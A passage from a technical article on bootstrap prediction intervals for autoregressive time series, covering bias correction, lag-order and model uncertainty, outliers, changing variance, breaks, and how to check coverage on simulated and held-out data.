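| 1 | 2.70 | 2.48 | 3.92 | 3.92 | 94.5% |
| 4 | 1.97 | 1.41 | 6.79 | 6.17 | 91.0% |
| 10 | 1.05 | 0.45 | 8.43 | 6.91 | 87.9% |

At the longer horizons, most of the loss of coverage comes from the interval being too short. If the series had ended at zero, the centre would be right whatever the coefficient, but coverage would still be only 92.5% four steps ahead and 89.2% ten steps ahead. In simulations with 25 observations, Novo and Sánchez-Sellero found that the coverage of every method fell as the coefficient rose, and that it fell more four steps ahead than two.

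Fitting a separate regression for each horizon avoids raising an estimate to a power. *Local Projections or VARs?* (2025), a guide for macroeconomists, recommends such regressions for measuring the effects of shocks, because their confidence intervals are more robust at long horizons and in persistent data. That advice concerns confidence intervals and may not carry over to forecasts. In Li's simulation, described earlier, prediction intervals from separate regressions had lower coverage than the Thombs–Schucany intervals, although that series was much less persistent.

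### Counting the bias twice

The refitting bootstrap moves the centre of the interval even further towards zero. It generates its artificial series with the estimate 0.828, which is already too low, and least squares then underestimates that coefficient. The re-estimated coefficients average about $0.828 \times (1 - 2/25) = 0.762$, so the simulated values one step ahead centre on 2.29 instead of 2.70.

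The predictive root nearly cancels the bias in the original coefficient estimate because refitting reproduces that bias in the simulated forecasts. The simulated future values centre on $0.828 \times 3 = 2.48$ and the simulated forecasts on 2.29, so the roots, which are the differences between them, average 0.20. Adding this to the point forecast of 2.48 gives 2.68. In general, the refitting bootstrap multiplies the correct centre by $(1-2/n)^2$, while the predictive root multiplies it by $(1-2/n)(1+2/n) = 1 - 4/n^2$.

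| Steps ahead | Correct centre | Plug-in | Refitting bootstrap | Predictive root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.70 | 2.48 | 2.29 | 2.68 |
| 4 | 1.97 | 1.41 | 1.01 | 1.81 |
| 10 | 1.05 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

(These figures raise the average coefficient to a power, which is only approximately the average of the powers.)

The predictive root lengthens the interval much less. It simulates the future with the original estimate, 0.828, so shocks still fade too quickly. Ten steps ahead, the simulated future values have a standard deviation of 1.76 instead of 2.15, and allowing for estimation error raises it only to about 1.8.

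The cancellation also requires artificial series. Random weights re-estimate the coefficient on the real data, so the new estimates scatter around 0.828 with little further bias. A percentile interval from random weights therefore includes the bias once, like the plug-in interval, and a predictive root from random weights has almost no bias to subtract. For coefficients above 0.7 with normal or chi-squared innovations, Novo and Sánchez-Sellero found that the percentile version covered better than the root version. The percentile version probably did better because it simulates some futures with coefficients well above the estimate, which lengthens the interval at longer horizons. With $t$ innovations, the root version was slightly better.

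### An experiment with a persistent AR(2)

Pascual and colleagues simulated a hard case, the AR(2) model $y_t = 1.75y_{t-1} - 0.76y_{t-2} + a_t$. Its inverse roots are 0.95 and 0.80, so the effect of a shock has two components, one shrinking by 5% per step and the other by 20%. Because the components have opposite signs and the negative one shrinks faster, the effect grows before it fades. A shock of 1 raises the series by 3.3 eight steps later.

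The table shows the coverage of nominal 80% intervals three steps ahead when the innovations are normal, with average lengths in brackets. An interval from the true model has length 7.83.

| Method | 25 observations | 50 observations | 100 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | 70.0% (7.31) | 75.7% (7.60) | 78.0% (7.74) |
| Backward refitting (Thombs and Schucany) | 70.1% (7.28) | 75.2% (7.49) | 77.6% (7.70) |
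| Backward refitting with corrected shocks (Breidt, Davis and Dunsmuir) | 72.7% (7.44) | 76.3% (7.68) | 78.0% (7.74) |
| Forward refitting (Pascual and colleagues) | 73.3% (8.07) | 76.9% (7.83) | 78.3% (7.80) |

With 25 observations, forward refitting gives intervals that are longer on average than the ideal but cover only 73.3%. Their length varies greatly between series, with a standard deviation of 2.43, which by a rough calculation lowers coverage by about 3.5 percentage points. Most of the remaining shortfall comes from intervals in the wrong place.

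The misses are nearly balanced, with 13.9% of future values below the interval and 12.8% above it, but the intervals may still be centred in the wrong place. A forecast that returns to the mean too fast is too low when the series ends above its mean and too high when it ends below it. These errors cancel when averaged over many series. A forecaster whose series has just reached a peak should expect more misses above the interval than below it.

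Extra length does not fix undercoverage with other innovation distributions either. With 25 observations and one innovation in ten very large, nominal 95% intervals from forward refitting were 11% longer than the ideal but covered 87.8%, compared with 87.5% for the plug-in interval.

### Correcting the bias before and inside the bootstrap

The alternative is to correct the coefficients. Berkowitz and Kilian trace this idea to Pope and Nicholls, who proposed in the late 1980s that the bias be removed before resampling. However, the coefficients estimated on the artificial series are also biased, so correcting only before resampling is not enough.

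Kim (2001), in *Bootstrap-after-Bootstrap Prediction Intervals for Autoregressive Models*, corrects at both points. The first bootstrap measures the bias and the second builds the interval. Mahmudah (2024) sets out the steps in *Bootstrap-after-bootstrap for autoregressive models*:

1. Fit the AR($p$) model forwards and backwards by least squares, and keep both sets of residuals.
2. Generate many artificial series from each fitted model and re-estimate its coefficients on them. The average of the new estimates minus the original estimate is the estimated bias.
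3. Subtract the estimated bias from each original estimate.
4. Starting from the last $p$ real observations, generate an artificial past with the corrected backward coefficients and resampled backward residuals.
5. Estimate the forward coefficients on that artificial series, and correct these for bias too.
6. Simulate one future from the last $p$ real observations, using the corrected coefficients from step 5 and resampled forward residuals.
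7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 and take percentiles.

Step 5 reuses the bias estimate from step 2 because estimating a new one for every replicate would require a bootstrap inside the bootstrap. With 1,000 replicates at each level, that would take a million refits.

The same corrections work with the forward scheme. In the AR(1) example, series generated with a coefficient of 0.828 give estimates that average 0.762, so the estimated bias is −0.066 and the corrected coefficient is 0.894. Series generated with 0.894 give estimates that average 0.823. Without a further correction, the simulated values one step ahead would be centred on 2.47, practically the plug-in centre. Adding 0.066 to the new estimates raises their average to 0.889 and the centre to 2.67. The centre is then 1.87 four steps ahead and 0.92 ten steps ahead, both closer to the correct values than the centres from the predictive root.

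Persistent series also need care with starting values. In a model like the AR(2) above, about 28% of the slower component of the starting value remains after 25 steps. Discarding the first 100 values removes it, but if the estimated model is explosive, meaning that shocks grow over time, those 100 steps can take the series far outside any realistic range. Berkowitz and Kilian describe an alternative that Stine used, which starts each artificial series from a randomly chosen run of $p$ consecutive observations.

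Dividing each replicate's error by its estimated standard error, a standard refinement for confidence intervals, is unreliable here. The standard error depends on the coefficient, so bias in the coefficient distorts it too. With 25 observations, the standard error is 0.087 for a coefficient of 0.9, 0.112 for 0.828 and 0.130 for 0.762. Berkowitz and Kilian report that, without a bias correction, intervals built this way for the effect of a shock over time can fail badly in small samples.

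### Keeping the corrected coefficient below one

A bias correction can push a coefficient past 1. With 25 observations and an estimate of 0.95, adding 8% gives 1.026. In a model with this coefficient, the effect of a shock grows at every step, and the interval widens far too quickly at long horizons.

The usual remedy, due to Lutz Kilian, reduces the size of the correction in small steps until the model is stationary. Here it would leave the coefficient just below 1. *Bias-corrected bootstrap prediction intervals for autoregressive model* (2010) proposes stable spectral factorization, which replaces an explosive model with the stationary one that has the same pattern of correlations. For an AR(1) this means taking the reciprocal, so 1.026 becomes 0.975. In the paper's simulations, the factorization gave tighter and more stable intervals than Kilian's adjustment. The example is consistent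 with the tighter intervals, since ten steps ahead the forecast error from future innovations has a standard deviation of 2.84 with a coefficient of 0.975 and 3.13 with 0.998.

Sørbye and colleagues correct the bias with a curve that predicts the true coefficient from the estimated one. They fitted the curve to 10,000 simulated series for each of 191 coefficients between −0.95 and 0.95, using a transformed scale that keeps the corrected coefficient between −1 and 1. With 15 observations, the correction raises estimates above 0.5 to nearly 1.

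Their comparison of estimators also matters for the sieve bootstrap. For AR(2) models with 15 and 30 observations, the Yule–Walker method was clearly the most biased of those they tested. Alonso and colleagues use this method in the sieve, and it is the default in R's `ar` function. For a short persistent series, a sieve with another estimator or a bias correction is a better choice.

### Other corrections

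Correcting the bias in the coefficients does not fully correct a forecast several steps ahead, because the forecast uses non-linear functions of them. Suppose the true coefficient is 0.9 and the estimate is equally likely to be 0.8 or 1.0. The estimate is unbiased, but its fourth power averages 0.705, while the true value is 0.656. Clements and Taylor (2001), in *Bootstrapping prediction intervals for autoregressive models*, therefore consider a further correction for this bias, in addition to correcting the coefficients and allowing for estimation error.

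Another approach is to aim for an estimate with the right median instead of the right mean. Raising positive numbers to a positive power preserves medians, as a Box–Cox transformation does, so the fourth power of such an estimate in an AR(1) model also has the right median. The Andrews–Chen estimator extends this idea approximately to models with more lags. The Roy–Fuller estimator adjusts the coefficient by an amount that depends on a test statistic for a unit root (a coefficient of exactly 1).

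Clements and Kim (2007), in *Bootstrap prediction intervals for autoregressive time series*, compared bootstrap intervals that used these two estimators with intervals that used bootstrap bias correction. All three methods were better than no correction, and Roy–Fuller was generally the best. Clements and Kim also tested the Roy–Fuller intervals with the number of lags chosen by an information criterion.

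Kim's R package *BootPR* (RDocumentation, 2023) has `BootAfterBootPI` for the bootstrap-after-bootstrap and `Andrews.Chen` for the median-based estimator. Its `Stine.Shaman` function uses a bias formula instead of a first bootstrap.

### What the corrections cost

Correcting the coefficient widens the intervals mainly at longer horizons, where they were too short. If the innovation variance is known and estimation error is ignored, raising the coefficient from 0.828 to 0.894 leaves the length of the one-step 95% interval at 3.92. The length rises from 6.17 to 6.73 at four steps ahead, and from 6.91 to 8.28, or by 20%, at ten steps ahead. The correct lengths at those two horizons are 6.79 and 8.43.

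The correction also makes the estimate more variable. Sørbye and colleagues averaged their method's results over the whole range of coefficients. With 15 observations, the method reduced the bias of the maximum likelihood estimate from −0.080 to −0.0015 but raised its variance from 0.055 to 0.084, so the root mean squared error rose from 0.263 to 0.286. With 30 observations, the bias fell from −0.037 to −0.0004 and the root mean squared error rose only from 0.171 to 0.174. A corrected coefficient therefore gives a better-centered interval on average, but with 15 observations it can give a worse one for a particular series.

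In simulations of stationary, near-unit-root and unit-root models, Kim found that standard bootstrap intervals were often too narrow, especially with roots at or near 1. Bootstrap-after-bootstrap intervals were accurate and conservative in nearly all cases. They may be conservative partly because Kim's method, when forecasting $K$ series together, gives each interval a nominal coverage of $1-\alpha/K$ so that all $K$ contain the future values at once with probability at least $1-\alpha$. This usually makes the intervals somewhat too wide as a set.

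Results on real data are similar. In *Beyond point forecasting*, Kim, Wong and colleagues (2011) compared five kinds of interval on 13 monthly series of tourist arrivals in Hong Kong and Australia. Only the uncorrected autoregression gave unsatisfactory intervals. The same model with a bias-corrected bootstrap was generally the best of the five, with tight intervals and accurate coverage, particularly at long horizons. It did better than seasonal ARIMA and exponential smoothing models, so the plain autoregression probably performed poorly because of its estimated coefficients, not the form of the model.

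For one-step forecasts, the Pan–Politis predictive root is usually enough, because the bias affects only the interval's centre and the root removes most of it. At longer horizons the coefficients need correcting, even in a moderately long series. With 200 observations, a constant and a true coefficient of 0.95, the estimates average about 0.931. At that average, 49% of a shock remains after ten steps, compared with 60% under the true coefficient.

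## Wrong, uncertain or changing models

The repairs so far improve the estimates of a model whose form is right, but with real data no forecaster can be sure that it is. In *A state space framework for automatic forecasting using exponential smoothing methods*, Hyndman, Koehler and colleagues (2002) compared intervals from exponential smoothing models with values held out of the fitting. According to Hyndman's summary in *Prediction intervals too narrow* (R-bloggers), nominal 95% intervals may cover only 71% to 87% of such values.

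Hyndman lists four sources of forecast uncertainty: the random errors, the parameter estimates, the choice of model, and whether the process behind the data will continue. Refitting accounts for the first two. The interval leaves out the other two, however many replicates are drawn, because every simulated future follows the same chosen model.

### Coverage on nine known processes

With real series, we can rarely tell which of these sources caused a miss, because nobody knows the true model. In *Foundation or Formula?*, Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026) simulated 200 series of 24, 48, 96 and 200 observations from each of nine known processes and forecast the next 12 values. They compared classical methods that choose a model automatically with TimesFM-3, a neural network of 330 million parameters that Google pre-trained on more than a trillion data points. TimesFM-3 gives only the 10th to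 the 90th percentiles of its forecast, so the widest interval they could compare was 80%. The classical intervals come from formulas that assume normal innovations, not from the bootstrap.

Averaged over the processes, the classical intervals undercovered with 24 observations and covered at least 80% with 96 or more. TimesFM-3's intervals covered 80% to 83% at every length. These averages combine large errors in opposite directions. TimesFM-3's coverage ranged from 58% to 92% across the 36 combinations of process and length. The table shows coverage by process, averaged over the four lengths. AutoARIMA selects an ARIMA model and AutoETS selects an exponential smoothing model, both by an information criterion.

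| Process | TimesFM-3 | AutoARIMA | AutoETS |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR(1) | 81.7% | 77.7% | 85.2% |
| ARMA(1,1) | 81.7% | 76.6% | 87.4% |
| ARIMA(1,1,1) with drift | 70.4% | 70.6% | 61.8% |
| Seasonal ARIMA | 84.6% | 75.6% | 66.1% |
| Exponential smoothing with trend and season | 81.8% | 72.4% | 68.6% |
| Level with a sudden break | 85.9% | 98.6% | 98.7% |
| Growth that levels off | 84.5% | 83.3% | 76.5% |
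| Intermittent demand (mostly zeros) | 81.8% | 83.6% | 84.3% |
| AR(1) with changing variance | 80.7% | 76.0% | 82.5% |

AutoARIMA's coverage averages 77.0% without the break process, which raises the average over all nine processes to 79.4%, close to the nominal level. AutoARIMA undercovers on all four processes that an ARIMA model describes exactly.

TimesFM-3 was less reliable outside this design. On 1,000 monthly series from the M4 forecasting competition, its 80% intervals covered 76.5% of actual values, compared with 80.1% for a combination of classical methods. When Ebrahim and colleagues extended the simulated horizon to 48 steps, TimesFM-3's coverage fell from 78.8% over the first 12 steps to 76.0% over the last 24, and AutoARIMA's fell from 76.0% to 72.0%.

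AutoETS covered 78.4% of the official M4 test values at the nominal 80% level. The shortfall is much smaller than in 2002, but the M4 series were long, with a median of 281 observations, and the different nominal levels make the two results hard to compare.

### An uncertain order

Too few lags leave autocorrelated residuals, which can be remedied with the extra lags or residual blocks described earlier. Too many lags are harder to notice because they only make the residuals smaller. With 24 observations from the three non-seasonal ARIMA processes above, AutoARIMA's point forecast errors were 10% to 14% larger than those of an ARIMA model with the true orders.

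Choosing the order from the data also makes a wrong choice look convincing. Suppose a series follows an AR(1) model and the forecaster uses Akaike's information criterion (AIC) to choose between an AR(1) and an AR(2). In a long series, the AR(2) has the lower AIC about 16% of the time, and only when its estimated second coefficient is at least 1.4 standard errors from zero. With 50 observations, the estimate must be above 0.2 or below −0.2, although the true value is zero. A refitting bootstrap that keeps the AR(2) then generates every artificial series with this spurious coefficient. The re-estimated coefficients scatter around the wrong value, and the interval doesn't account for the possibility that the second lag doesn't belong in the model.

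Kilian (1998) proposed the endogenous lag order bootstrap in *Accounting for Lag Order Uncertainty in Autoregressions*. In each replicate, the forecaster reapplies the lag selection rule to the artificial series, fits a model of the selected order, and simulates the future from the last real observations. One replicate might use an AR(1) and the next an AR(3). The model that generates the artificial series should have a generous number of lags, because the rule will seldom select a third lag in series from an AR(1), even if the real process needs one.

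Kim (2002), in *Bootstrap Prediction Intervals for Autoregressive Models of Unknown or Infinite Lag Order*, chose the order by AIC and compared several bootstrap and formula-based intervals. The bootstrap-after-bootstrap, which corrects the coefficients for bias, was substantially better than the rest, especially in small samples and near a unit root. Kim's 2004 article, *Bootstrap prediction intervals for autoregression using asymptotically mean-unbiased estimators*, replaced the first bootstrap with a faster bias correction, which made it practical to re-select the order in every replicate. Those intervals performed very well in small samples. A short, persistent series therefore needs both bias correction and order re-selection, because re-selection alone leaves the coefficients biased.

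Lu and Wang extend the idea to ARMA models:

1. Fit a long autoregression to the real series and generate an artificial series from it, as in the sieve bootstrap.
2. Fit all 36 ARMA models with up to five autoregressive and five moving-average terms to the artificial series, and record the best one according to a bootstrap version of AIC.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2, generating 1,000 artificial series in all, and count how often each pair of orders wins.
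4. Run the predictive-root bootstrap on the real series with each winning pair, using replicates in proportion to its count, and pool the roots.

With 1,000 roots for each win, this takes 36,000 model fits for the selection and a million refits for the interval.

For an ARMA(1,1) with normal innovations and 50 observations, the pooled 95% interval covered 96.6% and was 4.47 long, while the interval from a single AIC choice covered 90.4% and was 3.96 long. Pooling plausibly improves coverage, but these figures are not a reliable measure of how much. Lu and Wang draw future values from the fitted model, and their formulas average over futures but not over series, so each setting seems to rest on one series. The pooled interval's length goes from 4.47 to 5.61 and back to 4.45 as the series grows from 50 to 75 to 100 observations. All 16 figures for the ARMA(1,1) with 200 observations are also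 identical to those for an ARMA(1,2) with 25, so at least one set is probably a copying error.

### A wrong form

Two models can fit a short series about equally well and give very different intervals. The series from the previous section, which ended at 3, has an AR(1) coefficient of 0.9 and an innovation variance of 1. With 25 or 50 observations, it is hard to distinguish from a random walk, in which shocks never fade. Both models leave nearly uncorrelated residuals. Ten steps ahead, the AR(1) gives a 95% interval from −3.2 to 5.3, and the random walk gives one from −3.2 to 9.2.

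The AR(1) interval covers 74% if the series is a random walk, and the random-walk interval covers 98% if the series follows the AR(1). Pooling equal numbers of simulated futures from both models gives an interval of −3.2 to 8.2, which covers 92% in the first case and 98% in the second. Averaging the two models' limits instead gives an upper limit of 7.2 and 88% coverage if the series is a random walk. Ebrahim and colleagues tested a combination that averages percentiles in this way, and they note that it gives a narrower distribution than pooling when the models disagree.

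When a model lacks a component, its misses usually follow a pattern in time. A model without seasonality, for example, tends to miss in the same months each year. With 24 months of data from a seasonal exponential smoothing process, AutoETS never chose a seasonal model, and its average error was 2.7 times that of repeating last year's values. Re-selecting the model in each bootstrap replicate would not help much, because two seasonal cycles are too few for the selection rule to pick a seasonal model. The forecaster has to specify one from outside knowledge, such as the fact that the data are monthly.

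Faymonville, Jentsch and Paparoditis (2025), in *Predictive inference for discrete-valued time series*, measured how bootstrapping from a wrong model affects coverage. They studied counts, for which an exact 95% prediction interval generally does not exist. In their example, the next value is 0, 1 or 2 with probability 89%, and including 3 raises this to 98%. They therefore choose a set of values, estimate the probability that the next count falls in it, and compute a confidence interval for that probability. Coverage here means how often the confidence interval contains that probability, not how often it contains a future value.

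Their forecasts come from a Poisson model, in which each unit present stays with a fixed probability and the number of new units follows a Poisson distribution. The parametric bootstrap generates artificial series by simulating the fitted model, and the non-parametric bootstrap generates them from the observed frequencies with which one value followed another. The table shows the coverage of nominal 95% intervals, from 500 simulated series per setting.

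| True process | Bootstrap | 100 obs. | 500 obs. | 1,000 obs. | 5,000 obs. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrivals more variable than Poisson | Parametric | 87.2% | 92.2% | 89.0% | 91.4% |
| Arrivals more variable than Poisson | Non-parametric | 89.2% | 94.2% | 93.0% | 93.2% |
| Poisson count whose mean depends on the last value | Parametric | 89.2% | 90.2% | 92.2% | 92.4% |
| Poisson count whose mean depends on the last value | Non-parametric | 89.8% | 91.4% | 94.0% | 94.4% |
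| The fitted Poisson model | Parametric | 90.0% | 93.0% | 94.6% | 95.6% |
| The fitted Poisson model | Non-parametric | 90.6% | 93.0% | 94.0% | 95.2% |

Each figure has a standard error of about 1 to 1.5 points, so a single difference is weak evidence. But the parametric bootstrap covers less than the non-parametric one in all eight comparisons where the model is wrong, by 0.6 to 4 points. When the model is right, the non-parametric bootstrap does practically as well as the parametric one.

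These intervals target the probability that the best-fitting Poisson model would give, which is not the true one if the model is wrong. Faymonville and colleagues tested how often intervals from a large-sample formula covered the true probability. When the arrivals were more variable than the Poisson model allows, coverage fell from 72% with 100 observations to 29% with 5,000, because a longer series narrows the interval around the wrong value. Intervals based on the observed frequencies covered the true probability 89% and 94% of the time, but they were about four times as long. A prediction interval from a wrong model also allows for variation in future innovations, so its coverage settles at a wrong level rather than continuing to fall as the series grows. With mixture innovations, the plug-in interval's coverage settled at 90%.

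Comparing a model's forecast with one made without the model can reveal that the model has the wrong form. On 404 days of transaction counts from the Deutsche Börse exchange, a model with Poisson arrivals estimated a 0.32 probability that a day without transactions would be followed by another. The observed frequencies gave 0.49, and the two confidence intervals did not overlap. A model with geometric arrivals also gave 0.49.

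### Outliers

An additive outlier, such as a recording error, changes only one observation. An innovative outlier is an unusually large shock that also affects later values through the model's dynamics.

Additive outliers distort both the coefficients and the residuals. Suppose an AR(1) series with coefficient 0.5 has 100 observations, five of which are too high by 5. The least-squares coefficient then averages about 0.26, because the outliers add variance but no autocorrelation. Each outlier also leaves a large positive residual at its own date and a negative one at the next. About 5% of the residuals are then far too high, and a 95% interval leaves only 2.5% above its upper limit, so the outliers determine that limit.

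In-sample outliers that do not recur therefore cause overcoverage. *Robust bootstrap prediction intervals for univariate and multivariate autoregressive time series models* (Beyaztas and Shang, 2020) simulated this AR(1) and contaminated 1%, 5% or 10% of the observations with the value 5. Nominal 95% intervals from least squares generally covered 98% or more. Four robust estimators did no better, because the bootstrap still resampled the outliers' large residuals.

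Their own method downweights the residuals as well as the data. Residuals get a weight below 1 where their density is much higher than a normal distribution predicts. The forward refitting bootstrap then uses weighted estimates and multiplies the residuals by their weights. With additive outliers, this kept coverage close to 95% and made the intervals much shorter. But with innovative outliers of size 3, the weighted intervals undercovered at short horizons, while the others overcovered.

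When Beyaztas and Shang put additive outliers in the future values instead, every method undercovered, and coverage fell further as the number of outliers rose. The forecaster therefore has to judge whether the outliers will recur. Downweighting outliers suits a mistyped figure or a one-off strike, but it would be harmful with the mixture innovations from the first section, where one shock in ten is very large. An interval that covers 95% of the ordinary shocks and none of the large ones covers 85.5% of future values.

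An outlier at the end of the series needs separate treatment, because the weights do not change the observations the simulation starts from. If the last value in the AR(1) example is 5 too high, the forecast is 2.5 too high, and a 95% interval from the true model covers the next value only 29% of the time. The forecaster should check the last $p$ observations by hand and replace an obvious error with its fitted value.

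### Changing variance

A log or Box–Cox transformation does not help when calm and turbulent periods occur at any level of the series, as they often do in financial data. A GARCH(1,1) model describes these by updating the innovation variance at each step:

$$\sigma_t^2 = \omega + \alpha_1 a_{t-1}^2 + \beta_1 \sigma_{t-1}^2.$$

Ebrahim and colleagues used $\omega = 0.1$, $\alpha_1 = 0.1$ and $\beta_1 = 0.85$, which give a long-run variance of 2. If the current variance is 2, a shock of 4 raises the next variance to 3.4, and a shock of 1 lowers it to 1.9.

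The residuals of such a series are uncorrelated, but their squares are correlated. Average coverage is only slightly lower than for a series with constant variance. In the table of nine processes, AutoARIMA covered 76.0% with changing variance and 77.7% for the ordinary AR(1). Coverage conditional on the current variance changes much more. A normal 95% interval that uses the long-run variance covers 99.4% of next values when the current variance is 1, and 83.4% when it is 4. The misses therefore cluster in turbulent periods, when they are likely to matter most.

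Resampling ordinary residuals has the same defect, because it mixes shocks from calm and turbulent periods. The forward refitting bootstrap can include the variance equation:

1. Estimate the equations for the series and its variance, and divide each residual by its estimated standard deviation.
2. Generate an artificial series from both equations with resampled standardised residuals, and estimate all the coefficients again.
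3. Return to the real series and compute the next variance with the new coefficients. Draw a standardised residual, multiply it by the standard deviation to get the shock, and use that shock to update the variance for the following step.

Each simulated path then starts from the current level of volatility. The simulated shocks also affect later variance, so the forecast distribution several steps ahead has heavier tails than a normal distribution.

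The wild bootstrap can measure the uncertainty in the coefficients without a variance model. It keeps each residual at its own date and multiplies it by a random number with mean 0 and variance 1, so volatile periods stay volatile in every artificial series. *Bootstrapping Autoregressions with Conditional Heteroskedasticity of Unknown Form* (2002) proves that such methods give valid confidence intervals for a wide class of errors, including GARCH and stochastic volatility models. A prediction interval also requires shocks for dates that have no residual yet, so the forecaster still needs a model of the future variance.

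### Breaks

Ebrahim and colleagues use a break process whose level drifts slowly, then jumps by ten standard deviations of the noise 70% of the way through the sample. The classical 80% intervals covered 96.6% to 99.9% of future values, while TimesFM-3's covered 83% to 89% and were about half as wide.

The jump widens a formula-based interval in two ways. First, it leaves at least one very large residual, which inflates the variance estimate because that estimate averages the squared residuals. If one residual is 10 and the others are typically 1, the estimated variance is about 5 with 24 observations and 1.5 with 200. The interval is more than twice as wide as it should be in the short series and 22% too wide in the long one. Second, because the jump lasted, a model fitted to the whole series treats too much of each ordinary fluctuation as permanent. In the extreme case the fitted model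 is a random walk, whose forecast error 12 steps ahead has a standard deviation 3.5 times that of one step ahead.

Resampling the residuals would reduce the first effect at short horizons but would not reduce the second. One step ahead, a single very large residual lies beyond the 80% limits and does not affect them. Twelve steps ahead, with 24 observations, 41% of simulated paths would include the jump at least once, which is enough to move the upper limit. With 200 observations, only 6% would.

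The forecaster can add a variable to the model that is 0 before the break and 1 after it, which removes the jump from the residuals. Fitting the model only to the data after the break also works but leaves seven of 24 observations. If the break date is unknown, a break test computes a statistic for every candidate date. Beyaztas and Shang ran one on monthly returns of the Brazilian exchange rate against the dollar and found no clear break.

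No method can forecast a break that comes after the sample ends, so Ebrahim and colleagues placed their break inside the sample. If the level shifts by two standard deviations of the innovations just after the last observation, a 95% one-step interval from the true model covers the next value 48% of the time. The residuals all predate the shift, so only later misses can reveal it. If the 95% one-step intervals are correct, both forecasts miss on the same side in about one of every 800 pairs of consecutive forecasts. A run of misses on one side therefore suggests that the level has moved, while misses on both sides suggest a higher variance.

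After such a run, the forecaster can refit the model with a level shift or recalibrate the interval on recent held-out errors. The only protection beforehand is to include breaks in the simulation. If the level has jumped about once in 100 months, each simulated month can include a jump with probability 0.01, so about 11% of 12-month paths contain one. If upward and downward jumps are equally likely, nearly 6% of paths have an upward jump and nearly 6% a downward one. This moves the 95% limits a long way out but the 80% limits only slightly. Because the rate and size of the jumps are estimated from one or two past events, the width of the resulting 95% interval is largely a matter of judgement.

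## Checking the coverage and correcting the interval

A forecaster can't tell from an interval alone whether it undercovers, or why. One way to find out is to simulate series from the fitted model, so that the forecaster knows the true process. Another is to forecast data held back from the fitting, which also shows the effect of a wrong model but gives far fewer outcomes to count.

### Simulating from the fitted model

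1. Fit the model to the real series, and treat the fitted coefficients and centred residuals as the true process.
2. Generate an artificial series of the same length from this process.
3. Apply the whole interval procedure to the artificial series, including any choice of lags or Box–Cox power.
4. Simulate 1,000 futures from the end of the artificial series with the coefficients from step 1, and record the share that fall inside the interval (its conditional coverage).
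5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for several hundred series and average the shares.

If step 4 used the coefficients estimated from the artificial series, the check would leave out estimation error. With 50 observations and the forward refitting bootstrap, 500 series take about eight minutes at the speeds Novo and Sánchez-Sellero reported. If conditional coverage varies between series by about 7 points, the average coverage over the 500 series has a standard error of 0.3 points. With one future per series, the standard error is about 1 point.

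The simulation estimates how much coverage the procedure loses in a series of this length when the model is right. It cannot detect a wrong model or a break, because every artificial series is generated from the fitted model. It can also underestimate the loss, because resampled residuals contain no shock larger than those already seen, and least squares makes the simulated process less persistent than the real one. For a persistent series, the forecaster should repeat the check with bias-corrected coefficients.

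### Forecasting held-out data

1. Fit the model to the early part of the series and compute intervals for each horizon of interest.
2. Record whether each actual value falls below, inside or above its interval.
3. Move the end of the fitting data forward by one observation and repeat the whole procedure, again including the choice of lags and power.
4. Compute the empirical coverage separately for each horizon.

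At each step, the fitting data can either keep all earlier observations (an expanding window) or drop the oldest one (a rolling window). Shang (2025), in *Bootstrap prediction intervals for the age distribution of life-table death counts*, used an expanding window on Australian deaths by age from 1921 to 2020. Fitting first to the initial 80 years gives 20 forecasts one year ahead, 19 two years ahead and only one 20 years ahead. Shang also averages over 111 ages, but this adds less information than 111 independent series would, because a bad year raises deaths at many ages at once.

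Held-out forecasts show only the combined effect of all the causes of undercoverage that were active in the test period. If coverage is 94% in the simulation and 85% on held-out data, the cause is probably the model's form or a change in the process. Held-out forecasts can't show the effect of changes that haven't happened yet. They can also overstate the coverage of a method that the forecaster picked because it did best on the same data.

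### How many forecasts a verdict needs

The main limit on the held-out check is sampling error. If an interval's true coverage is 95%, the coverage estimated from 40 independent forecasts has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.95 \times 0.05/40}$, or 3.4 percentage points. Such an interval misses two of the 40 on average, but it misses four or more 14% of the time. An interval that covers only 90% misses two or fewer 22% of the time.

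Distinguishing 90% coverage from 95% takes several hundred forecasts. If the true coverage is 90%, a two-sided test of 95% coverage at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting the shortfall with about 185 independent forecasts, and a 95% chance with about 340. Ten years of monthly data provide 120 forecasts.

Forecasts several steps ahead provide even less information about coverage, because their errors overlap. Two 12-step forecasts made one month apart share 11 of their 12 future innovations, so if one misses, the other probably does too. For a random walk with normal innovations, 100 consecutive 12-step forecasts estimate coverage about as precisely as 19 independent ones. For three-step forecasts from an AR(1) with coefficient 0.6, the equivalent is 71. Keeping only forecasts that don't overlap would be worse, since it would leave only about eight of the 100 12-step forecasts. One-step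 misses can also cluster, because neighbouring fits use nearly the same data and have nearly the same estimation error.

Zhai, Cheng and Wu (2026), in *Conformal Coverage for Time Series*, work out the standard error for an interval whose width comes from $m$ earlier forecast errors and which then faces $k$ new outcomes. It is

$$\hat\sigma\sqrt{1/m + 1/k}.$$

If the errors are independent, $\hat\sigma^2$ is $\alpha(1-\alpha)$. Otherwise, the forecaster divides the earlier errors into blocks, computes the share of errors in each block that the interval would have covered, and multiplies the variance of these shares by the block length.

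Zhai and colleagues' motivating example is an interval for electricity demand that should cover 90% of outcomes but covers 85%. With 100 earlier errors and 100 new outcomes, the standard error of the measured coverage is 4.2 points if these are independent, so the shortfall could easily be chance. If clustering triples the variance, the standard error is 7.3 points. Zhai and colleagues also warn that when dependence fades extremely slowly, the measured coverage does not follow a normal distribution even in long samples, and the usual test fails.

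### Where the misses fall

The total number of misses is less informative than separate counts of misses above and below the interval. Suppose that, of 200 outcomes, 10 fall above their one-step forecast intervals and none fall below. Coverage is exactly 95%, but if misses were independent and equally likely on either side, all ten would fall on the same side with probability 1/512. Treating a skewed distribution as normal can produce this pattern.

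For a persistent series, it also helps to split the forecasts by whether the series was above or below its mean, because misses after peaks and misses after troughs cancel in the overall count.

Measuring coverage separately at each horizon matters for the same reason. In one version of Shang's method, the nominal 95% intervals for Australian women had an average coverage of 96.8% over the 20 horizons, but coverage at individual horizons missed 95% by an average of 3.7 percentage points because it was too low at short horizons and too high at long ones.

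The timing of misses is also informative. Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating interval forecasts*, objected that most evaluations tested only average coverage and implicitly assumed a constant variance, even where that was clearly false. If 200 one-step forecasts include ten misses, chance alone produces about 0.45 back-to-back pairs of misses on average, so three or four pairs suggest that the variance changes over time. Computing coverage separately for calm and turbulent periods tests this more directly.

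### The interval score

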